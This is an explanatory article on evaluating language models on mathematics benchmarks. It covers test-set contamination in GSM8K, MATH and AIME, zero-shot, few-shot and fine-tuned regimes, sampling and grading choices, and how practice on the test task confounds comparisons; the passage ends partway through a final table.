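# Few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation of language models, and checking mathematics benchmarks for training-data overlap

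## What a benchmark score measures and what contamination is

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with known answers. A program marks a model's answers, and the score is the percentage that are correct. People who treat this score as a measure of skill, for instance at school mathematics, assume that the problems were not in the model's training data. Often they were, because language models train on text from the open web, where many benchmark problems appear with their solutions. Contamination is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close variants in a model's training data.

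### Training and grading

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from web pages. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training teaches the model to follow requests. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on example replies. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own replies, and training adjusts its weights to favor those that earn a reward, such as replies with a correct final answer. A model that has had post-training of this kind is called instruction-tuned.

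In practice, the stages are not clearly separated. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that several developers, including those of GLM-130B, Qwen and InternLM-2, mixed tasks with answers into pretraining. So a base model may already have trained on many exam-style questions.

Benchmark makers usually release a training split, which anyone may train a model on, and a test split, which is reserved for scoring. Both are normally free to download, so only convention keeps developers from training on the test split. Training on the training split is legitimate, but it gives a model an advantage over one that never saw that data. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI included the training splits of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, in GPT-4's training data and said so in its technical report.

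Mathematics suits automatic grading because the answer is usually short. The grading program finds the final answer in the model's output and compares it with the key, ignoring everything before it, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning passes. The comparison also needs rules about what counts as the same answer, and these rules affect scores. The MATH grader, for example, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignores spaces. The testing company Vals AI, which ran a 500-problem version of MATH, replaced the original grading code with a later one that handled differently formatted answers better, according to its *MATH 500* page.

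### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

GSM8K is the easiest of the three standard sets. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write about 8,500 word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. The whole set is public, including a written solution to every problem. Because the writers composed the problems for the benchmark instead of scraping them, copies in training data should mostly come from the benchmark's own release.

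*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty, and each has a public step-by-step solution. Many had been on a contest forum for years before the benchmark existed. The models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics solved 8 and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

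MATH-500 is the set of 500 MATH test problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept for evaluation in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They were training a model to check solutions line by line and wanted more training problems, so they moved the other 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set, which they published as PRM800K. A model trained on PRM800K can still be evaluated on MATH-500, but its score on the full MATH test split would be invalid because nine tenths of those problems would be in its training data.

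The Mathematical Association of America runs the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on a training method for language agents, there are two exams a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The median contestant has historically solved four to six of the 15, according to Vals AI's *AIME* page. AIME has no training split, but earlier years' exams serve as one in practice, and MATH also contains AIME problems. Contestants and teachers post solutions publicly.

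A year of AIME is also a very small test, with only 30 problems. If a model has probability *p* of solving a typical problem and the test has *n* problems, the standard error of its score is roughly √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). At *p* = 0.5, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for AIME, compared with 2.2 for MATH-500 and 1.6 for GSM8K. Memorising one problem it would otherwise have failed raises a model's score by 3.3 points on AIME and a tenth of a point on GSM8K. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 papers and averaged the results, which reduces random variation from sampling, but the two papers still contain only 60 problems.

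### Where the scores stand, and who still uses them

The best models now score too close to the maximum on these sets for the results to separate them. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent contests, already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated in this sense. Vals AI retired MATH-500 in January 2026, when the top score was 96.40%, and AIME that April, when the top score was 98.13%. Scores were also high on new problems. GPT-5.5 reached 97% on AIME 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), also from the MathArena project, and Microsoft AI (2026) reported 94.5% for its MAI-Thinking-1. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and does not list GSM8K, MATH or AIME.

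*Beyond Benchmarks* says the older sets remain useful for testing smaller models and for measuring what a new method adds. Smaller models still have plenty of room to improve. On the final MATH-500 leaderboard, Meta's open Llama 3.1 scored 44.4% in its 8-billion-parameter version and 65.0% in its 70-billion-parameter version. *Seirênes* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method, reports that the method raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026.

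Researchers also use the same benchmarks to choose pretraining data. In the original MATH paper, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a 0.1-billion-parameter model on a large collection of exercises and found that it performed about as well on MATH as a fine-tuned model 130 times its size. Contamination is especially damaging in comparisons of training data, because a model trained on one mixture may score higher only because that mixture contains more of the test problems.

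### What can leak, and in what form

A leak can consist of a question, a question with its solution, or an answer alone, and it can be an exact or altered copy. Here is an invented test problem in the style of GSM8K: "A ferry makes 7 crossings a day from Monday to Saturday and 4 crossings on Sunday. It carries 18 cars on each crossing. How many cars does it carry in a week?" The ferry makes 42 crossings from Monday to Saturday and 46 in all, so the answer is 46 × 18 = 828.

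| Leak | What the training data holds | What a model can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Question with solution, verbatim | The problem above, then "6 × 7 = 42; 42 + 4 = 46; 46 × 18 = 828" | Wording, method and answer |
| Question only | The problem above and nothing else | Wording |
| Answer only | "Ferry problem: 828" in an answer key | The answer, if the model can connect the label to the problem |
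| Reworded | "A ferry with room for eighteen cars sails full seven times daily, but only four times on Sundays. Find its weekly total of cars." Answer: 828 | Method and answer |
| Translated | "Un ferry fait 7 traversées par jour du lundi au samedi et 4 le dimanche. Il transporte 18 voitures à chaque traversée. Combien de voitures transporte-t-il en une semaine ?" Answer: 828 | Method and answer, if the model handles French well |
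| Numbers changed | The same story with 9 crossings, 5 on Sunday and 20 cars. Answer: 1,180 | Method; the memorised answer would now be wrong |

Researchers disagree about whether leaked test questions without answers count as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, limit the term to leaks that give some signal about the correct answer. This generally excludes questions alone, although they expect training on them to raise scores. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, count such leaks as contamination of the text. The wider definition seems safer in mathematics, because a developer who finds a problem without a written solution in a pool of training material can have a stronger model write one, after which the leak includes both the problem and its solution.

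Leaking answers without their questions seems less harmful, though the evidence comes from an older model. When Palavalli and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the reference summaries from a summarisation test but left out the documents, it did worse than a model with no leak. A list of integer answers would probably help even less, unless each answer were labelled with something like the contest year and problem number.

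Translation hides the overlap between a benchmark and the training data. Cheng and colleagues report that models can overfit to a translated test set and then score higher on the English original, while existing detection methods miss the contamination. The effect nearly vanishes in languages with little training text. Translated versions of the mathematics sets exist. For instance, the model card *Solar Open2 250B* gives a score of 97.7 on a Korean AIME 2025.

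Test problems with changed numbers are the borderline case between contamination and training on the test task, with no agreed line dividing them. A copy of the ferry problem with three new numbers counts as contamination because it is a close variant of a test item. Training on ten thousand new word problems about shops, trains and pocket money is training on the test task, since the data is of the same kind as the benchmark but contains none of its items.

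### How test problems get into training data

Forums are the oldest route by which test problems enter training data. The Art of Problem Solving site holds decades of contest problems, with solutions from many participants. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) drew 6,469 problems and 14,223 solutions from it. A web crawl that does not include the MATH benchmark's files can still collect MATH test problems from forums, with solutions that differ from the official ones.

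Other copies come from the benchmarks themselves. GSM8K is in a public repository on GitHub, where *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) obtained it, and also has a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. New contests are copied too. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026*, a ready-made test for language models, loads its 30 problems from a third-party copy on Hugging Face. Each copy is another file that a crawler can find, and a developer who blocks the original address does not block the copies.

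Test problems can also enter a training set unintentionally, through other training sets it was built from. *Seirênes* took its training problems from two public collections, OpenR1-Math and DAPO-Math-17K. These draw on a third, NuminaMath 1.5, which includes material from AIME and its qualifying contests. The paper acknowledges that its training pool may therefore overlap with AIME 2024.

Synthetic data is harder to judge. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as Python programs. Fine-tuning on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on the GSM8K test split from 44.6% to 68.2%. Most of that gain could come from practice on new problems. But if the generator was trained on the test items, it may reproduce some of them with small changes, and the fine-tuned model then trains on them too. Test questions may also enter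 training data after a benchmark is released, when people paste them into a chat service that uses conversations to train its next model.

Models can memorize some of this material. Xu and colleagues gave models the beginnings of benchmark examples and checked whether they continued them word for word. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from 2023, got every tested continuation right for 223 examples from the GSM8K training split, 67 from the MATH training split and 25 from the MATH test split.

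Exposure means that a given model has trained on a given test item, so it has to be established separately for each model. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and before that of the Qwen3 models dated July 2025. *Seirênes* points out that, as far as pretraining is concerned, the same 30 problems are therefore a fair test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not of those Qwen3 models, which could have trained on them.

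### Ability, practice and memory in one number

A model can answer the ferry problem correctly for several reasons. It may use general ability to work out that Monday to Saturday is six days and do the arithmetic. It may have had practice at the task from training on thousands of school word problems, so it writes out the steps and puts one number at the end, where the grader checks. Or it may have seen this very problem in training and reproduce 828. A benchmark score combines all three, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

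Palavalli and colleagues similarly distinguish language understanding, prior understanding of the task and contamination, and they tried to measure the last two separately. They continued GPT-2 Large's pretraining on test examples in one run and on an equal number of similar examples from outside the test set in another, then fine-tuned both models on the training split. In summarisation the two models mostly scored about the same, so seeing the test examples in pretraining gave little advantage over seeing similar ones. A model fine-tuned directly on the test split, however, scored higher than all the others. Results in mathematics may well differ, because GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and a summary has no single correct answer to memorise.

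The evaluation regime, meaning how testers prepare and ask a model before scoring it, affects how much each ingredient contributes to the score. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.42% on AIME when it could reason at length before answering and 76.88% when it could not. The problems were the same in both runs, so the 18.5-point difference came from how the model was asked. On the original MATH test in 2021, GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 3.0% with a few solved examples in the prompt and 5.6% after fine-tuning on the task. Solved examples mainly show a model the expected form of an answer. Fine-tuning gives a model practice it may have lacked, so it can reduce differences between models with different training histories. Neither method corrects for test problems that a model has already memorised.

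## Choosing between zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation

The right evaluation settings depend on what the score is for. The tester decides how many solved examples to put in the prompt, whether those examples include the working, how to sample an answer and how a program will read it. Some of these choices shift a mathematics score by a point and others by tens of points.

### What each regime measures

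A zero-shot test with a product's normal settings measures how the model performs as shipped. It suits instruction-tuned models, since few users include solved examples with their questions. A base model's zero-shot score depends partly on whether it responds to the prompt as a question to answer. Solved examples in the prompt make the task clear without changing the weights, so researchers usually use few-shot tests to compare base models. Fine-tuned evaluation measures what a model can do after further training, and the result depends on the fine-tuning data and settings as well as on the model.

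Fine-tuning is most useful when underestimating a model would have serious consequences, for instance when a safety tester wants to know what someone with access to the weights could make it do. A low score from prompting may mean that the model lacks the skill or only that the format is unfamiliar, and fine-tuning largely rules out the second explanation.

How much fine-tuning adds depends on earlier training. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained Google's PaLM models further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers to produce the Minerva models. With four solved examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 1.5% on MATH, and after fine-tuning on the MATH training split it scored 5.6%. Minerva of the same size scored 14.1% with the four examples and between 12.9% and 13.4% after fine-tuning.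 The team chose the fine-tuned checkpoints by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the fine-tuned scores and so strengthens the evidence that Minerva gained nothing from fine-tuning.

The gap can be much wider where a model has seen little relevant text. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 open models of up to 15 billion parameters on Maltese tasks. Fine-tuned models with 126 to 300 million parameters beat all 55 models prompted zero-shot on every task that had training data except sentiment analysis, where some prompted models beat one of the fine-tuned ones. Previous exposure to Maltese best explained which prompted models did well.

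Fine-tuning adds to a model's abilities as well as revealing those it already had, so a fine-tuned score estimates how well the model can perform after that amount of training and is weak evidence of what it could do beforehand. Train-before-test applies this idea to rankings by giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing them.

### How many examples, and where they come from

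Solved examples normally come from the training split, or from earlier years' exams for AIME, because examples from the test split would give away answers.

Lewkowycz and colleagues used the same four MATH examples for every question. They drew eight training problems at random, dropped those containing code for diagrams, and kept four so that most prompts would fit into 1,024 tokens. Longer prompts were cut from the beginning, starting with the first example.

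*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same eight handwritten examples for GSM8K and three other sets of word problems. Three random sets of eight from the GSM8K training split worked about as well, and the order of the examples made little difference in arithmetic. Order can matter far more in classification. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test from 54.3% to 93.4%.

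The wording of the prompt also affects the score, so a tester who tries ten prompts on the test split and reports the best result will overstate the model's ability. It is safer to choose the prompt on training problems or to report the spread over several prompts. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, provides five wordings of each task for this purpose.

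Adding more examples to the prompt does not reliably raise the score. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), five models sorted the same 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the categories, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 penalises both missing articles that belong in a category and assigning articles to it wrongly.

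| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do the task properly, but its score collapsed with eight. Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five models, lost 27 points with two examples, and recovered only part of that loss with more.

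Output format explains some of that drop. The first grading program could not find a category in 19.5% of the 70B model's answers with no examples, and in 76% with five. Between zero and five examples, the score dropped 54 points under that program but 12 under a corrected one, which produced the figures in the table. Between zero and two examples, it dropped 43 points under the first program and 27 under the corrected one. Answers the first program could not read therefore account for most of the apparent drop at five examples, but just over a third of it at two.

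The remainder calls for caution. Dwivedi and Soni say the first program failed when the category name appeared inside a longer sentence, but the code they print would have found it. A prompt with fewer than four examples cannot show all four categories, and the study used one fixed set of examples for each count, sorted by category. The dip at low counts may therefore come from which examples were used rather than how many.

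The study also limited answers to 20 tokens, too few to show working, so its results don't show whether examples help or harm models that reason at length. Short worked examples might hurt such a model if it imitated their brevity, but this is conjecture.

Other results are similarly mixed. In Micallef and Borg's tests, adding one example to the prompt raised the average score on all the text-generation tasks they tried it on, but it helped on some classification tasks and slightly hurt on others. Kytöniemi and colleagues went from zero to five examples to try to keep tasks on which their 2.15-billion-parameter models gave unstable results. Scores rose by only about 5%, and the team dropped the tasks. It seems best to try a few different numbers of examples for each model, using problems outside the test split.

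### Worked reasoning or bare answers

An example can give only the answer or also the steps leading to it. For the ferry problem, a bare-answer example ends in "828", and a worked one has "6 × 7 = 42; 42 + 4 = 46; 46 × 18 = 828". Wei and colleagues called these written steps a chain of thought. A model writes one token at a time, and each can depend on those before it. If the model has to give the answer immediately, it must do all the arithmetic before writing the first digit.

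Early results conflicted on whether models do better when they write out a solution before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues found that doing so lowered their largest GPT-2 model's score on MATH from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that a mistake in one step caused errors in the rest of the solution. On the easier GSM8K problems, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 20.6% when fine-tuned to write out solutions and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer.

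Wei and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, and most models below 10 billion did worse with worked examples than with examples that gave only the answers. Fine-tuning let Cobbe and colleagues' much smaller model benefit from worked solutions, so the threshold probably applied to learning from a prompt to work through problems step by step rather than to reasoning in general.

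Wei and colleagues also tested why reasoning steps help. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, it scored about the same as when it gave only the answer, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Putting the reasoning after the answer also did not help. Writing only an equation made little difference on GSM8K, where the hard part is often translating the word problem into arithmetic.

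The choice between zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation no longer applies to current models, which developers train to reason before they answer. Evaluators only have to decide how many tokens to allow. If the limit is too low, the model runs out of tokens before it reaches a final answer, and the grader marks the problem wrong.

### Chat template or raw text

A chat template is the set of markers that a developer puts around each message during post-training to separate the user's words from the model's. An instruction-tuned model normally needs its own template at test time, because otherwise the prompt doesn't resemble the conversations it was trained on. A base model's training data may not have included those markers, and it does better with plain text in a consistent problem-and-solution format.

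When a few-shot test uses the template, the tester can put all the solved examples into one user message or present them as earlier turns of a conversation, and the two prompts may give different scores. The usual trouble with a base model is that it finishes the answer and then invents another problem. The tester needs a rule for cutting the output off after the answer, or a grader that extracts the last number will take it from the invented problem.

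For multiple-choice tests, the tester also has to decide whether to list the options in the prompt. According to Kytöniemi and colleagues, instruction-tuned models benefit from having the options listed. Base models typically do better when the tester leaves the options out and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each one as a continuation. Using one format for both kinds of model can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

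### One answer or many

In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token. This takes little compute and is, in principle, repeatable. In sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Sampling can give a different solution each time, so the tester has to decide how to combine several solutions into one score.

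Accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's single answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample has probability *q* of being correct, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would pass it 96% of the time with 64 samples.

A tester who draws *n* samples for a problem and finds *c* correct can estimate pass@k for any *k* up to *n* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct answer.

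In majority voting, the tester draws *k* samples, groups them by final answer and submits the most common one. Suppose a model answers the ferry problem with 828, the correct answer, in 40% of samples, with 756 in 30% (by leaving out Sunday), and with various other numbers in the rest. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many samples will almost always pick 828. If 756 appeared in 40% of samples and 828 in 30%, the vote would almost always be wrong, while pass@k would still approach 100% as *k* grows.

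The choice makes a large difference. These are the MATH scores that Lewkowycz and colleagues report for one model, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, with the same four examples:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 0.6 | 21.8% |
| One greedy answer | 26.5% |
| Majority vote over 256 samples | 42.0% |
| Pass@256 | 84.5% |

Pass@k is the measure most easily inflated by lucky answers. Random guesses between 0 and 999 would get a pass@256 of about 23% on AIME. Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to problems that the model had answered correctly only once in 256 attempts and judged about 30% of them to have faulty reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated that the true pass@256 was above 68%. About 8% of correct greedy answers had faulty reasoning overall, but the figure was 30% at the hardest level.

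Voting makes sense if the people who use the model would also vote, and if the report includes how much compute it used. On MATH, voting over 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy achieved with the largest number of samples. Pass@k is informative when something outside the model, such as a proof checker, can identify the correct attempt. Otherwise, a user with 256 answers does not know which one is correct.

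With any of these methods, a model that solves half the problems has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 problems and 9 on 30, as given earlier. For a model that solves 90%, the standard errors are 1.3 and 5.5 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. Two models that score around 50% would therefore need to be about 6 points apart on 500 problems, or 25 points apart on 30, for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models problem by problem often allows smaller differences to be detected, because models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

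### Extracting and grading the answer

Solved examples also help the grading program find the final answer. Each of Minerva's four examples ended by stating the final answer in the same wording, and the grader searched the model's output for that wording. It then removed units, currency signs and formatting, and used SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, to test whether two expressions were equal. The SymPy check, which treats 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal, raised the 62-billion-parameter model's greedy score from 26.5% to 27.6%.

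Errors in this code can do far more damage. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found one while studying memorised MATH solutions with EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used free program for running benchmarks. When they submitted the benchmark's own reference solutions for grading, the solutions scored only about 70%.

MATH solutions put the final answer inside a "boxed" command. The problem arose because the harness stripped this command before passing the reference answer to Math Verify, the component that checks whether two answers are equal. Without the command, Math Verify could not recognise some expressions, such as the fraction 9/7. The harness therefore marked some correct answers as wrong, and even a perfect model would have scored about 70%.

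The harness's developers fixed the fault in version 0.4.8, released in August 2025, by passing on the complete reference solution. Earlier versions may give Math Verify scores that are too low on "minerva_math" and related tasks. The fault probably affects comparisons between old and new scores more than rankings of models within one version.

Running the reference solutions through the grader takes minutes and would have exposed this fault. This check does not catch answers that a model phrases unexpectedly, as the 70B Llama did in the news task. To find these, Dwivedi and Soni recommend reporting the share of answers that the grader could not read and keeping a sample of raw outputs for inspection.

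### Why the early scores do not line up

The first published results on MATH and GSM8K came from different evaluation methods, but people often quote them as one series. In the original MATH paper, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.9% and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored 5.2%. GPT-2 had trained on a large collection of exercises and then on the MATH training split. GPT-3 was instead given a prompt containing eight problems with final answers but no worked solutions, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for models of that size. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which model was better at mathematics.

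Cobbe and colleagues combined fine-tuning on GSM8K with a second model that judged solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the training split, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. A calculator also did the arithmetic whenever the model marked a calculation.

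In 2022, the best results began to come from few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM with 540 billion parameters, prompted with eight worked examples, scored higher than fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. Minerva then scored higher still, partly by taking a majority vote over several sampled answers.

| Benchmark | Model | Regime | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-2 1.5B | Fine-tuned, bare answer | 6.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
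| MATH | GPT-3 175B | 8 examples, bare answers | 5.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MATH | PaLM 540B | 4 worked examples, greedy | 8.8% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| MATH | Minerva 540B | 4 worked examples, greedy | 33.6% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| MATH | Minerva 540B | The same, vote over 64 | 50.3% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 6B | Fine-tuned, worked solutions, calculator | 20.6% | Cobbe and colleagues |
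| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | 8 worked examples, no calculator | 56.5% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | Worked examples, vote over 40 | 74.4% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Minerva 540B | 8 worked examples, greedy | 58.8% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Minerva 540B | The same, vote over 40 | 78.5% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |

Some pairs of rows do allow a fair comparison. PaLM and Minerva at 540 billion parameters both took MATH with worked examples and one answer per problem, so the 25-point difference comes almost entirely from Minerva's extra training. The next 17 points come from voting alone. On GSM8K, Minerva was ahead of PaLM under either method, but comparing its single-answer 58.8% with PaLM's voted 74.4% would wrongly suggest that the mathematical training had done harm. Voting can also reverse an ordering by size, as when the 62-billion-parameter Minerva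 scored 43.4% on MATH with a vote, well above the 540-billion-parameter model's single-answer score.

Two forecasts based on a single regime greatly overestimated the model size needed. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated in 2021 that, if the trend with size continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would take 10^16 parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K. A year later, Minerva exceeded 40% on MATH and came within two points of 80% on GSM8K with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters. Both forecasts extrapolated from how scores grew with size under one method, but Minerva used different training data and a different method.

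### What to state beside a score

Papers often leave out details that a reader would need in order to repeat a test. *Llemma* (2023), which introduced an open model for mathematics, points out that an earlier paper specified neither its prompt nor its number of examples. *Llemma* itself copied Minerva's scores from the original paper and, for lack of computing power, gave no voted scores for two of the models it compared. A score is usable by others if these facts accompany it:

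- the exact model version, whether it is a base or an instruction-tuned model, and any fine-tuning, with the data and the rule for choosing the checkpoint
- the benchmark version and the number of problems
- the full prompt, including the number and source of the examples and the chat template
- whether the model reasoned before answering, how many tokens it could use, and whether it had tools such as a calculator
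- the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of samples, and how the tester combined them
- the grading program and its version, and the share of answers it could not read
- the standard error

The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% (standard error 0.6) on the 5,000 MATH test problems. Its plain-text prompt contained four fixed worked examples from the training split, and it generated one answer of up to 512 tokens per problem, using greedy decoding and no tools. The grader took the final answer from a fixed closing sentence and used SymPy to check whether it equaled the reference answer.

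## Comparing models that have practised the task to different degrees

Two models can take the same test under identical settings after very different amounts of practice, meaning training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, whereas researchers generally agree that test items should stay out of training data.

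Practice on benchmark tasks is easy to spot in some models and not in others. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing benchmark scores in trials, so the benchmarks shaped the data even where nobody added exercises on purpose. Searching the training data for test items would not detect any of these practices.

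### Few-shot scores on familiar tasks

A model that has already trained on thousands of examples of a task can get a good few-shot score without having worked out the task from the handful of examples in the prompt. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) uses its title phrase to mean that a task's training examples are in the model's training data, whether or not any test items are.

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models of the GPT-3 era on 16 classification datasets, some older and some newer than each model's training data. They compared each model's score with a baseline of always choosing the most common label. Models beat this baseline more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan also asked models to write examples of each task, and took success as a sign of task contamination. Among the 51 pairs of a model and a newer dataset with no such sign, the model beat the baseline by a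 statistically significant margin in only one.

The figure of one in 51 probably overstates the case. A capable model might invent a plausible example of a task it had never seen, and the rule would then remove the strongest models from the clean group. Li and Flanigan did use the scores of fine-tuned models to check that the newer datasets were no harder. Their evidence on individual tasks is noisier. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, scored 14.6 points above LLaMA on a sentiment task, and its fine-tuning data contained eight examples of that task. But it also gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples. They left out GSM8K because it was too hard for these models, so the study provides little evidence about mathematics. Its more general point still holds, which is that "few-shot" describes only the prompt, and the model may have practised the task earlier.

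### How much of the newer models' lead was practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of practice on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these training practices. A simple comparison of averages would be unfair because the two groups used different amounts of computing power. They therefore fitted this equation:

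*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

- *A* is the model's accuracy.
- *C* is its pretraining compute in arithmetic operations, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- *c*ₑ is the value of log *C* below which models do no better than guessing.
- *α* is the accuracy gained per unit of log *C* above that point.
- *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
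- *θ* is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- *r* is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and close to zero on GSM8K.
- *ε* is random error.

The estimate of *θ* was 19.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MMLU. The researchers then fine-tuned every model with three passes through the same practice material. For GSM8K this was about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections, and for MMLU it was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, which reduced *θ* to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

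The models still scored differently after fine-tuning. The equation still accounted for 96% of the variation on GSM8K, now almost entirely through compute, but the difference between models with similar compute disappeared. Before fine-tuning, for instance, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models, whose pretraining data probably contained little task material, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend.

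Cutoffs of September 2023 and January 2024 gave results similar to those from the November cutoff. Unequal tuning does not seem to explain the result either. On MMLU, the team used the best of five learning rates (which set how far each update moves the weights) for the newer models only, and the gap stayed at half a point.

### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models given practice should gain a similar lead over older models without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only models from before November 2023 and fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on a single pass through the practice material. The copies beat the untouched models by 22.3 points on GSM8K and 8.6 on MMLU. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

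This shows that practice can produce a 19-point lead and that equal fine-tuning can cancel a head start. Newer models may also have had some other advantage, such as cleaner web text, that heavy fine-tuning hid.

Another experiment tested whether the newer models had memorised test items. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) normally leave the options out of the prompt, and in that format the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so the lead probably came from practice at multiple choice. Similarly, removing the options from the MMLU prompts reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points.

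| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
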